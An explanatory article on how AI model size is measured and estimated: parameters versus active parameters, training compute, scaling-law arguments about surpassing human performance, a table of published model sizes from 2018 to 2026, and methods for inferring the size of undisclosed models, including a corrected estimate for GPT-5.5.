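# AI models with trillions of parameters and the pace of capability gains

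## Parameters, data, compute and the claim about human performance

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Such models power chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. Developers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The largest published models grew from about 100 million parameters in 2018 to 2.8 trillion in *Kimi K3* (2026), and their abilities rose quickly over the same years. Some prominent people in the industry conclude from this trend that AI will soon surpass humans at nearly every kind of mental work, but others think the conclusion does not follow.

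In much of the public debate, people conflate a model's parameter count, the computation used to train it, and how well it performs tasks. These have grown at different rates, and a model can lead on one while trailing on another.

### How training sets the parameters

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as numbers and processes them in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its parameters, adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the parameter count of a standard network as 12 × the number of layers × the square of the layer width, where the width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each piece of text. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, has 96 layers and a width of 12,288. The formula gives 174 billion parameters, and the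 official figure is 175 billion.

The parameters start out random, and training sets them by repeating one step many times. The network processes a stretch of text and, at every position, computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and their 16 billion words of text came to 23 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

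The training program then measures the error in the model's predictions. This measure, called the loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14 percent, and a loss of 1.5 means about 22 percent. Working backwards through the layers, the program calculates whether a slightly higher value for each parameter would have raised or lowered the loss. It shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves on to the next batch of text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, with a batch size of 3.2 million tokens. At that batch size, training takes roughly 94,000 rounds of adjustment.

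The number of training tokens measures how much text a model processes, including repeats, so it can differ from the amount collected. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on Wikipedia 3.4 times over but on less than half of their filtered web crawl, because they thought the better sources were worth repeating.

After pretraining, a model predicts text well but follows instructions badly. Post-training is everything developers do to the model after that, and it doesn't have to add any parameters. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes the post-training of a model of the same name from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The team generated large numbers of artificial examples of tool use and then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score.

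A model's ability can also change after training ends, because the user or the developer can let it compute for longer before it answers. The computation a trained model uses to answer is called inference compute. Kimi launched Kimi K3 with the maximum "thinking effort" as the default and lower settings to follow. The same parameters can therefore produce different scores on the same test, depending on how long the model runs.

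### Counting training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Estimating training compute requires knowing how many parameters are used to process each token, which depends on the model's design.

A dense model uses all its parameters on every token, so the number of parameters it stores (total parameters) equals the number it uses on a given token (active parameters).

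A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, or "experts", and runs only a few of them on each token. Its total parameter count can therefore far exceed the number of parameters active for any one token.

GPT-3 is a dense model, which means it uses all its parameters on every token. Kimi K2 is a mixture of experts that runs 8 of its 384 experts on each token, so about 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters are active.

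The standard estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting operations. As the network processes a token, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The backward calculation costs about twice as much as the forward one, which adds four.

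For GPT-3, the rule gives 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Brown and colleagues used a slightly more exact parameter count in the same calculation and got 3.14 × 10²³. For Kimi K2, the rule gives 6 × 32 billion active parameters × 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | Kimi K2 (2025) | Kimi K2 relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 175 billion | 1.04 trillion | 5.9 times |
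| Active parameters | 175 billion | 32 billion | 0.18 times |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 15.5 trillion | 52 times |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.2 × 10²³ | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 9.4 times |

The newer model is about six times as large as GPT-3 by total parameters, but less than a fifth as large by the parameters it uses on each token. Its training took about nine times the compute, entirely because the developers used 52 times as many tokens; they spent less computation on each. Even Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, uses fewer per token than GPT-3 did six years earlier. The "trillions of parameters" in headlines are a measure of storage and a poor guide to how much computation went into a model.

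GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that models of that period were trained on far too little text for their size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per parameter. Many developers now deliberately train on well over 20, because a smaller model with more training is cheaper to run. Kimi K2 was trained on about 480 tokens per active parameter but only 15 per stored parameter. The rule of thumb came from work on dense models, in which the two counts are the same, so it does not show which count to use for Kimi K2.

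Running a trained model requires only the forward calculation, which takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. That is 350 billion operations per token for GPT-3 and 64 billion for Kimi K2. With the same inference compute, Kimi K2 can write an answer more than five times as long and use the extra length for reasoning.

The 6ND rule is approximate. It leaves out part of the computation in attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another. Brown and colleagues put that part at less than 10 percent of the total for the models they examined. The rule also leaves out post-training unless one adds those tokens separately. Researchers also define N differently. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan's group excluded the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, while Hoffmann's group counted all parameters.

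These errors are small compared with not knowing N or D, which is usually the case for commercial models. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a dataset compiled by the research group Epoch AI, lists its best compute figures as accurate to within a factor of 3 and its speculative ones to within a factor of about 31. A ninefold difference, like the one between GPT-3 and Kimi K2, falls within that second margin.

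### The claim and its four links

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made a well-known version of the claim in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher, and said that this required only "believing in straight lines on a graph". Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, went further in a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He wrote that if the exponential continues, which he said was not certain, it can only be a few years before "AI is better than humans at essentially everything". Amodei co-wrote both the Kaplan and the Brown papers, so he knows this evidence first-hand, but his company also sells AI models.

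In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) objected that Aschenbrenner's case rests on assumptions that need much more scrutiny. An article in Fortune (2025) argued that scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate loss to model size, data or compute, are observed patterns that may stop holding. It also argued that they measure word prediction rather than comprehension.

Aschenbrenner's straight lines track compute and the efficiency of training methods, not parameter counts. He estimates that each grows about threefold a year, so their product, which he calls effective compute, grows about tenfold a year. He adds further gains from "unhobbling", meaning fixes such as tools and step-by-step reasoning that let a model use abilities it already has. At tenfold a year, effective compute would grow 10,000-fold in four years. But Aschenbrenner expected it to grow about 100,000-fold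 in the four years after GPT-4, which requires at least one of compute and training efficiency to grow faster than its past trend.

In its popular form the claim is simpler, and it has four links:

1. Models have grown.
2. The growth caused the gains in ability.
3. The growth and the gains will continue.
4. The trend then passes human performance.

Someone can accept the first link and doubt the rest, and much of the evidence people offer for the whole claim concerns only one link.

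Models have grown in parameter count. Anyone can check the count when developers publish a model's parameters, but otherwise it has to be estimated indirectly. The main risk is comparing different kinds of count, such as one model's active parameters with another's total parameters.

A record of model sizes and test scores rising together cannot establish that the growth caused the gains, because almost everything else about the models changed in the same years. Only an experiment that varies one thing at a time can, and its interpretation still depends on what the experimenters held fixed. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each, and found that results on most tasks improved fairly smoothly with size. But with the number of tokens fixed, compute rose 1,400-fold along with the parameters, so the comparison cannot separate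 their effects.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same amount of compute as the older Gopher, which had 280 billion. They used four times as much text, and Chinchilla outperformed the larger model across a wide range of tests.

The causes of improvement are even harder to separate when comparing released models. Kimi K2's developers changed the training algorithm and used a language model to rephrase some of the training text. Kimi K3's developers attribute a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over K2 to better design, training and data. Estimating how much each change contributed requires statistical analysis of many models. If better methods turned out to account for most of the improvement, AI might still overtake people, but forecasts would have to consider the supply of new ideas as much as the supply of chips.

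A fitted curve can't by itself show that the growth and the gains will continue, because it describes only the range over which it was measured. Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5 percent when data and compute are plentiful, so steady improvement requires multiplying the inputs again and again. They also noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Whether developers can keep multiplying the inputs depends on money, chips, electricity and text, and evidence about those comes from outside the experiments. Aschenbrenner himself named text as a possible obstacle. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, and one cleaned copy of a crawl of much of the internet held only about 30 trillion. He expected developers to find a way around the shortage, but he was predicting future research rather than extrapolating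 the trend.

**The trend passes human performance.** The loss curve does not show where human performance lies. Brown and colleagues showed that lower loss went with better results on many language tasks, which answers part of Fortune's objection, but a model can improve without outperforming people. Comparing the two requires giving them the same problems, and the outcome depends on which people take the test. On MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students, Aschenbrenner cites a score of about 40 percent for a computer science doctoral student who did not especially like mathematics and 90 percent for a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so a model scoring 60 percent would beat the student but fall well short of the medalist.

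Tests are also proxies for something else, usually a job. Brown and colleagues warned in 2020 that a model that nominally reaches human level on a benchmark may still fall below it on the underlying task. Claiming that AI will outperform people at work therefore requires evidence from work, or at least from tasks long and messy enough to resemble it.

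## The published record of model sizes, 2018 to 2026

Sizes are most certain for models whose parameters anyone can download. In *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, 问舟 (2026) reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte each. If a developer publishes only the design, anyone can calculate the number of parameters from the number and width of the layers. For other models, the public has to rely on the company's statements.

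The table lists models whose developers gave a size. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Model (developer) | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (OpenAI) | June 2018 | 117 million | 117 million | – |
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | – |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 300 billion |
| Switch Transformer (Google) | January 2021 | 1.6 trillion | – | – |
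| Wu Dao 2.0 (Beijing Academy of AI) | June 2021 | 1.75 trillion | – | – |
| M6-10T (Alibaba) | October 2021 | 10 trillion | – | – |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 540 billion | 540 billion | 780 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | over 15 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion |
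| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | over 32 trillion |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | – |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | – |
| Mistral Large 4 (Mistral) | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | October 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | – |
| MiniMax M4 (MiniMax) | December 2026 | 2.74 trillion | 66 billion | – |

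### The trillion-parameter models of 2021

Developers passed a trillion parameters in 2021 with mixture-of-experts models. Google had already used the design in 2020 for GShard, a translation system. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GShard had more than 600 billion parameters.

M6-10T is nearly five years older than Kimi K3, the largest model that people can download and use, but has more than three times as many total parameters. Alibaba's researchers built M6-10T to demonstrate a way of fitting a huge model onto few chips, and they trained it for about ten days on 512 GPUs, the processors that do most AI training. The French company Mistral trained Large 4 for roughly two months on 4,000 much newer GPUs, according to Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026). Mistral therefore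 used nearly 50 times as many GPU-days as Alibaba on a model with a tenth of the parameters, which shows that a developer can reach a very high parameter count with little training.

The largest dense model in the table is PaLM, from 2022. Everything above 540 billion total parameters is a mixture of experts.

### Faster growth after 2018 and the parameter gap

*Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) lists the sizes of 238 notable machine-learning models from the 1950s to 2022. A model qualified if it had more than 1,000 citations, widely accepted historical importance, a record result on a relevant benchmark, or an important use, such as in a major search engine. The dataset covers language, image recognition, games and other fields.

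Until 2018, model sizes doubled about every 39 months. From 2018 to 2022 they doubled about every four months, which is roughly eightfold growth a year, and language models were among the fastest growing. However, publication date explains less than a third of the variation in size (on a logarithmic scale) in the later period, so individual models vary widely around the four-month trend.

Villalobos and colleagues thought the later models might be better described as two groups. Among the 102 models below 20 billion parameters, size doubled about every eight months, while the 27 models above 70 billion showed no trend. GPT-3 was ten times as large as any earlier language model, and after that jump the largest models as a group stopped growing for two years. The researchers warned that splitting such a small sample three ways risks finding patterns in noise.

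They found few models between the two groups, in the range of 20 to 70 billion parameters, and called this scarcity the parameter gap. To test whether chance could have produced it, they simulated 10,000 datasets in which model sizes grew exponentially with random scatter. They put the probability of so wide a gap at about 1 in 100,000, which is too small for 10,000 simulations to measure directly. For language models alone the probability was about 2 percent, so the evidence for a real gap is good but much weaker than the first number suggests.

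The researchers favored two explanations, neither with much confidence. One is an engineering threshold. During training, a GPU of that period could hold only one or two billion parameters, because it also had to store the extra numbers that the training algorithm uses. A single machine with 8 or 16 GPUs could train a model of up to about 20 billion parameters. Larger models had to be split across machines, which required a lot of new code, and a developer who had done that work might as well build something much larger. But the practitioners the researchers wrote to did not mention this threshold as a major factor in their decisions.

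The other explanation is rivalry. After GPT-3, developers who wanted to set a record in text generation tended to build a model at least as large.

Some models did fall inside the gap. Anthropic had a 52-billion-parameter model that did not meet the dataset's criteria, and Google trained a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, which the researchers left out because they counted only the largest model in each paper. They expected the gap to close within a couple of years. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, would have fallen inside it. If the researchers' explanations are right, developers chose sizes partly to fit their hardware and partly to beat a competitor, so the sizes are poor evidence of how many parameters a given ability requires.

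### Why leading models shrank in 2023 and 2024

After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, leading models got smaller. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, calculated that if the growth between GPT-3 and GPT-4 had continued, models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. Instead, the best open-weight models at that time were Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion. Both are dense models with fewer parameters than GPT-3, and both outperformed the original GPT-4 on a combined benchmark score. OpenAI never published GPT-4's size, which Erdil took to be 1.8 trillion parameters. He estimated from prices and speeds that the leading closed models had also shrunk, to about a tenth of that size.

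Erdil attributed the change mainly to demand. Until 2023, developers tried to reach a given level of ability with as little training compute as possible, which under the scaling laws meant enlarging the model as their compute grew. Then ChatGPT and GPT-4 attracted far more users than developers had planned for, and the cost of answering questions began to rival the cost of training. It therefore made sense to save on running costs by overtraining, which means training a smaller model on more text than the scaling laws implied. Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 both came in a 70-billion-parameter version, but Meta trained the first on 2 trillion tokens and the second on about 15 trillion, which raised training compute more than sevenfold.

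Developers also turned to distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one. In the simplest version, the small model learns from text that the larger one generates. Erdil thought OpenAI and Anthropic had probably made GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way, though neither company had said so.

The switch from Kaplan's scaling laws to Hoffmann's also made models smaller for a given training budget, but this correction could happen only once.

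Reasoning models gave developers another reason to make models smaller. A chatbot used to be fast enough if it wrote at about the speed a person reads. But if a model writes ten tokens of reasoning for every token it shows the user, it has to be much faster to keep up, and smaller models are faster.

Finally, developers began training on text generated by other models, which takes a lot of compute to produce. This let them spend more compute on each training token without changing the model's size or the number of tokens.

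Only the correction to the scaling laws implies that earlier models were too large for their training budgets. The other causes, which concern the cost of running a model and new ways to use compute, are compatible with larger models being more capable. Still, models with fewer parameters than GPT-4 surpassed it within two years, so growth in parameters cannot explain the gains of that period.

### The return to larger models

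Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking. Better chips make large models cheaper to run, and he thought that a very small model might fail to keep track of long contexts or miss complex patterns, however long it reasoned. He gave an 80 percent chance that most of the next generation, due in early 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60 percent chance that sizes would grow less than tenfold over the following three years.

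Open-weight models took longer to reach a trillion parameters. Kimi K2 did so in July 2025, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 1.6 trillion in 2026. Kimi K3, in July 2026, was the first model in the table since M6-10T to exceed Erdil's figure for GPT-4. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot's researchers argued that open models had been relying on increasingly elaborate reinforcement learning while their size stayed around a trillion parameters, and that they would reach a limit if this continued.

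Two DeepSeek models give some idea of what extra parameters improve. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash has 284 billion, and the company trained both on more than 32 trillion tokens. Before post-training, they scored almost the same on BBH, a set of reasoning problems (87.5 and 86.9 percent). On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, the larger model scored 55.2 percent and the smaller one 30.1. The larger model also used nearly four times as many active parameters, and so nearly four times the training compute if the token counts were equal. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference comes from the total parameter count alone.

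In early December 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was still the largest open-weight model, tied with its successor at 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the successor's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max is smaller. Both SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba debuts Qwen3.8-Max model with 2.4T parameters* (2026) and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, which covers the release of the weights, give a total of 2.4 trillion. 钛媒体's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* gives 3.5 trillion for Qwen 3.8, but it also wrongly attributes Anthropic's Mythos 5 to OpenAI.

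MiniMax, another Chinese company, came within about 2 percent of Kimi K3 with M4, launched on December 3. At launch, MiniMax had not released the parameters but had promised to do so after safety evaluations, according to TrustList's *MiniMax M4*. Mistral released the parameters of Large 4 in October, as Stanciuc reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026).

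The largest model sizes in the news come from Elon Musk and describe models that the public cannot inspect. According to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), Musk announced in November 2025 that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as the models underlying Grok 3 and Grok 4. In April 2026, he said that seven models were in training, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, but did not say which would become Grok 5. Grok 5 was originally planned for the first quarter of 2026, but by early December it had not come out, and its predecessor, Grok 4.8, was still in beta testing.

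xAI said that a smaller model, Grok V9-Medium, had finished training by June 2026 with 1.5 trillion parameters. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reported that this was about three times the size of the model then in use, and that xAI planned a public release for the middle of that month. xAI's comparison implies about 500 billion parameters for the model in use in mid-2026, which is hard to reconcile with the roughly 3 trillion that Musk's comparison implies for Grok 4. Both would be true if xAI had moved its users to a smaller model in the meantime, as its competitors seem to have done in 2023 and 2024.

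### How fast the counts grew

GPT-3 has about 1,500 times as many parameters as GPT-1 and came out 23 months later. That is 10.5 doublings, or one every 2.2 months on average. Kimi K3 has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and came out 74 months later, which is four doublings, or one every 18.5 months on average.

| Period | Count | Change | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 to GPT-3 (23 months) | Total and active | 1,500 times | 2.2 months |
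| GPT-3 to Kimi K3 (74 months) | Total | 16 times | 18.5 months |
| GPT-3 to Kimi K3 (74 months) | Active | 0.6 times | none (fell) |
| DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K3 (19 months) | Total | 4.2 times | 9 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K3 (19 months) | Active | 2.8 times | 13 months |

From GPT-1 to Kimi K3, total parameters grew about 24,000-fold, doubling on average every seven months or just under. That average doesn't describe any part of the record very well, because more than ten of the fourteen and a half doublings came in the first two years. If developers had kept up that early pace, the largest model of July 2026 would have had more than 10²¹ parameters, hundreds of millions of times as many as Kimi K3.

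The trend in model size depends on the starting point. Active parameters have fallen since GPT-3, but they nearly tripled in the year and a half after DeepSeek-V3, because that model used unusually few parameters per token. Total parameters have shrunk since M6-10T in 2021. A chart that shows model size climbing smoothly to the present probably omits M6-10T or switches from dense models to mixtures of experts partway along.

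The amount of training text grew more steadily than either parameter count. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on over 100 times as many tokens as OpenAI used for GPT-3.

### What lists of published sizes leave out

Villalobos and colleagues used selection criteria that favor record-setting and much-cited models, so their list probably omits large models that performed poorly and attracted little attention. Mixing model designs can also create a false trend. In their data, the trend in size for language models above 70 billion parameters was flat without GShard and Switch Transformer, two early mixture-of-experts models. Including those two made the models appear to get smaller over time.

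Parameter counts also don't reflect improvements made after pretraining. Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro from K3 with much more reinforcement learning and some changes to the attention layers, leaving the published counts unchanged. On Agent Arena, which ranks models by how real users' sessions turn out, K3 scored 0.9 percentage points above the average model and K3.1 Pro scored 5.1 points above it, according to 问舟. MiniMax used the equivalent of 20 percent of M4's pretraining compute for reinforcement learning.

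The record's biggest omission is the size of the strongest models. Moonshot acknowledged when it announced Kimi K3 that the model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose sizes are kept secret by their developers. If those models are much larger than 2.8 trillion parameters, the largest models have grown faster than the 18.5-month doubling time since GPT-3 suggests. If they are smaller, the most capable models are not the largest.

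## Estimating the size of models whose developers do not disclose it

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the parameter counts of their leading models, so outsiders estimate them from a model's price, how fast it generates text, which facts it can recall and what chips it runs on, which is often known. The estimates are accurate to within a factor of two or three at best. That is enough to distinguish a 200-billion-parameter model from a 2-trillion one, but not a 3-trillion model from a 6-trillion one.

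### Price and speed

The chips that run a model have to read its parameters from memory to generate each token, so a larger model either generates tokens more slowly or needs more chips. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few experts for each token, but a server generates tokens for many users at once. Together, those tokens use nearly all the experts, so the chips have to read almost the whole model.

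Erdil based his 2024 calculation on the H200, an Nvidia chip that reads about 4.8 terabytes per second. At one byte per parameter, sixteen H200s would take about 23 milliseconds to read a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, which limits each user to about 43 tokens per second. Eight H200s could read a model of 200 billion parameters in about 5 milliseconds, which raises the limit to about 190 tokens per second. A provider can also raise the limit by spreading a model over more chips, but each token then costs more. Price and speed together therefore narrow down a model's size better than either does alone.

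Erdil used OpenAI's prices and generation speeds to estimate that GPT-4o has roughly 200 billion parameters, though he thought this could easily be wrong by a factor of two. In late 2024, OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4 Turbo generated at most about 55 tokens per second for each user, while GPT-4o generated 100 to 150. Erdil assumed that an H200 GPU costs $3 an hour and used an Epoch AI model of serving costs to calculate how cheaply and quickly a provider could run GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it. He concluded that GPT-4o had to be about an eighth the size of GPT-4 to generate comfortably more than 100 tokens per second at OpenAI's price, with some allowance for profit.

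Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $15 per million output tokens and generated about 60 tokens per second. A very efficient provider might have broken even serving GPT-4 at that price and speed. Erdil assumed that Anthropic was making a good profit, so he guessed that the model was smaller than GPT-4, with about 400 billion parameters.

Both estimates depend on GPT-4 having 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure that comes from unconfirmed leaks. The best support for it is indirect. In 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented figures for a model labeled "GPT-MoE-1.8T", and Nvidia works closely with the companies that buy its chips. If GPT-4 was half that size, Erdil's estimate of GPT-4o's size would also fall by about half.

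Profit margins are a bigger problem for estimates based on price. According to one forum calculation, Anthropic charges eight or nine times what Mythos 5 costs to run, even assuming the model has 10 trillion parameters. With margins that large, the same price could fit models of very different sizes. Speed is also an imperfect guide to size, because better software can make a model faster without making it smaller, for example by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them in one pass.

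Anthropic priced Opus 4.5 two-thirds lower than Opus 4.1, and the newer model also generated text faster. Some forum users concluded that the newer model was smaller. Others thought Anthropic had moved a model of the same size to Amazon's newer chips. The price alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

In *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, Lockwood (2026) applied the method to an OpenAI model, apparently GPT-4.5, that cost 15 times as much per token as GPT-4o at launch. Assuming OpenAI's margin on it was no higher than on GPT-4o, he inferred that it needed 15 times as many GPUs. Combined with Erdil's figure for GPT-4o, that suggests about 3 trillion parameters. If OpenAI priced the model high to discourage use, the true number is lower.

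*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses timing instead of prices. The method first estimates a model's width from its outputs, then combines the width with the delay before the first token of an answer to estimate the number of layers and parameters. On open models with more than 3 billion parameters, the parameter estimates were within 53 percent of the true counts. The delay also depends on the chips and how busy they are, and outsiders know less about both when the model is closed.

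### Knowledge of obscure facts

A model can work out the answer to an arithmetic problem, but it can only recall the year a small museum opened if that fact is stored in its parameters, which have limited capacity. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites measurements of about 2 bits per parameter in experiments with invented facts and about 3.6 bits in later work on memorization. A founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits, so at 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could hold at most about 220 billion such facts.

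In principle, then, counting everything a model knows would give its minimum size. Nobody can do that, and a short test covers too little knowledge to give a useful minimum, since 1,400 founding years would fit into about 6,300 parameters. Li instead measured how well models of known size answer obscure questions, fitted a line to the results, and used it to estimate the sizes of other models. The storage limit explains why size and accuracy might be related, but the estimates come entirely from the fitted line.

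Li's 1,400 questions fall into seven tiers of 200. The easier questions came mostly from GPT-5, and the harder ones came from the database Wikidata and records of computer scientists' publications. A typical hard question asks for a little-known researcher's field and one paper, colleague or institution connected with them. Li sorted the questions using six "landmark" models, ranging from one with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For example, a question is in the fourth tier if the fourth landmark answers it correctly and the third does not. The seventh tier holds questions that none of the six models could answer.

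A model's score, A, is its average accuracy over the seven tiers. Li fitted a straight line to the scores of 93 open-weight models,

A = α × log₁₀(N) + β

where N is total parameters, and found that each tenfold increase in size adds about 15.9 percentage points. Reading the line backwards gives the size of a closed model from its score. One percentage point corresponds to about 16 percent in size, so small errors in the score matter.

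Li tested the method by leaving out each open model in turn and predicting its size from the rest. The typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 86 percent of the predictions were within a factor of three. The 90 percent interval runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times it. Some predictions were far off. The method estimated 490 billion parameters for Nvidia's Nemotron-70B, which has 70 billion, and 18 billion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion.

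Size explains 91 percent of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91), but this figure makes the method look more accurate than it is, because the models range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters and almost any measure of knowledge would separate the smallest from the largest. Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models, which are the relevant comparison for today's leading models, total parameters explain 67 percent of the variation and active parameters 41 percent, as one would expect if a model stores facts across all its experts. The gap is partly due to the sample, because most of these models have similar numbers of active parameters and a narrow range makes any correlation look weaker.

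*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses a related test, in which a model is given fragments of well-known texts and predicts the next token. The more it has memorized, the larger it must be. Nikolić presents the results as conservative minimum sizes. They suggest that some developers made their models much larger from one generation to the next, while others kept theirs under a fairly strict limit.

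### How GPT-5.5 went from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion

The first version of Li's paper estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters, and the number spread widely on social media. Two outside researchers reran the analysis and found two serious problems.

The first version subtracted points for wrong answers, so a model that guessed badly could score below zero on a tier. The paper said these negative scores counted, but the code changed them to zero. This mostly raised the scores of small models, which guess more often. The fitted line became flatter as a result, so high scores translated into much larger size estimates. Ten extra points multiplied the estimated size by 4.8, compared with 2.3 when negative scores were kept.

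The researchers also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, mostly hard ones. Many asked about a scientist who shares a name with another scientist. After they fixed both problems, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion, with a 90 percent interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They did not believe the new estimate either, and took the drop as evidence that the method depends too much on small choices. Their version also fitted the open models less well than the original had.

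The paper's author accepted the criticism and explained that AI agents had produced the paper, code and questions in about four days without outside review. The reply listed ten combinations of scoring rules and calibration models, which gave estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. The author concluded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

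The revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers and leaves out 89 flawed questions. It puts GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The author's earlier reply gave 7.6 trillion under the same no-penalty rule. Li reports that removing the flawed questions changed the estimates for leading models by less than 5 percent, so something else in the revision must account for most of the drop.

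The line's fit to the open models doesn't show which scoring rule is right. Li found that changing the penalty barely affects the fit but changes some developers' estimates two- or threefold, because models differ in how readily they decline to answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6 percent, and its successor, Sonnet 4, scored 51.1 percent. On one of the hard tiers, the older model declined to answer 15 percent of the questions and the newer one 85 percent. Taken literally, the scores would mean that Sonnet 4 was less than a twentieth the size of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Li therefore treats the estimates for cautious models as minimums.

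Li also counts only two calibration points above a trillion parameters, so any estimate of several trillion extends the line beyond the data. Researchers could test the line up to 2.8 trillion with Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, which came out later.

### Comparing the estimates

For a few closed models, Li's estimates can be compared with another figure. The estimates below for GPT-4 and GPT-4o are derived from the scores in the revised paper, and the others are Li's own. All figures are total parameters.

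| Model | Revised recall estimate | 90% interval | Other figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.6 trillion | 0.2–2.0 trillion | 1.8 trillion (leaks) |
| GPT-4o | 0.4 trillion | 0.1–1.3 trillion | 0.2 trillion (Erdil) |
| Grok 4 | 2.0 trillion | 0.6–6.3 trillion | 3 trillion (Musk) |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.7 trillion | 0.2–2.2 trillion | 0.5 trillion (Musk) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion | 1.1–11.2 trillion | 10 trillion (forum estimate for Mythos 5) |

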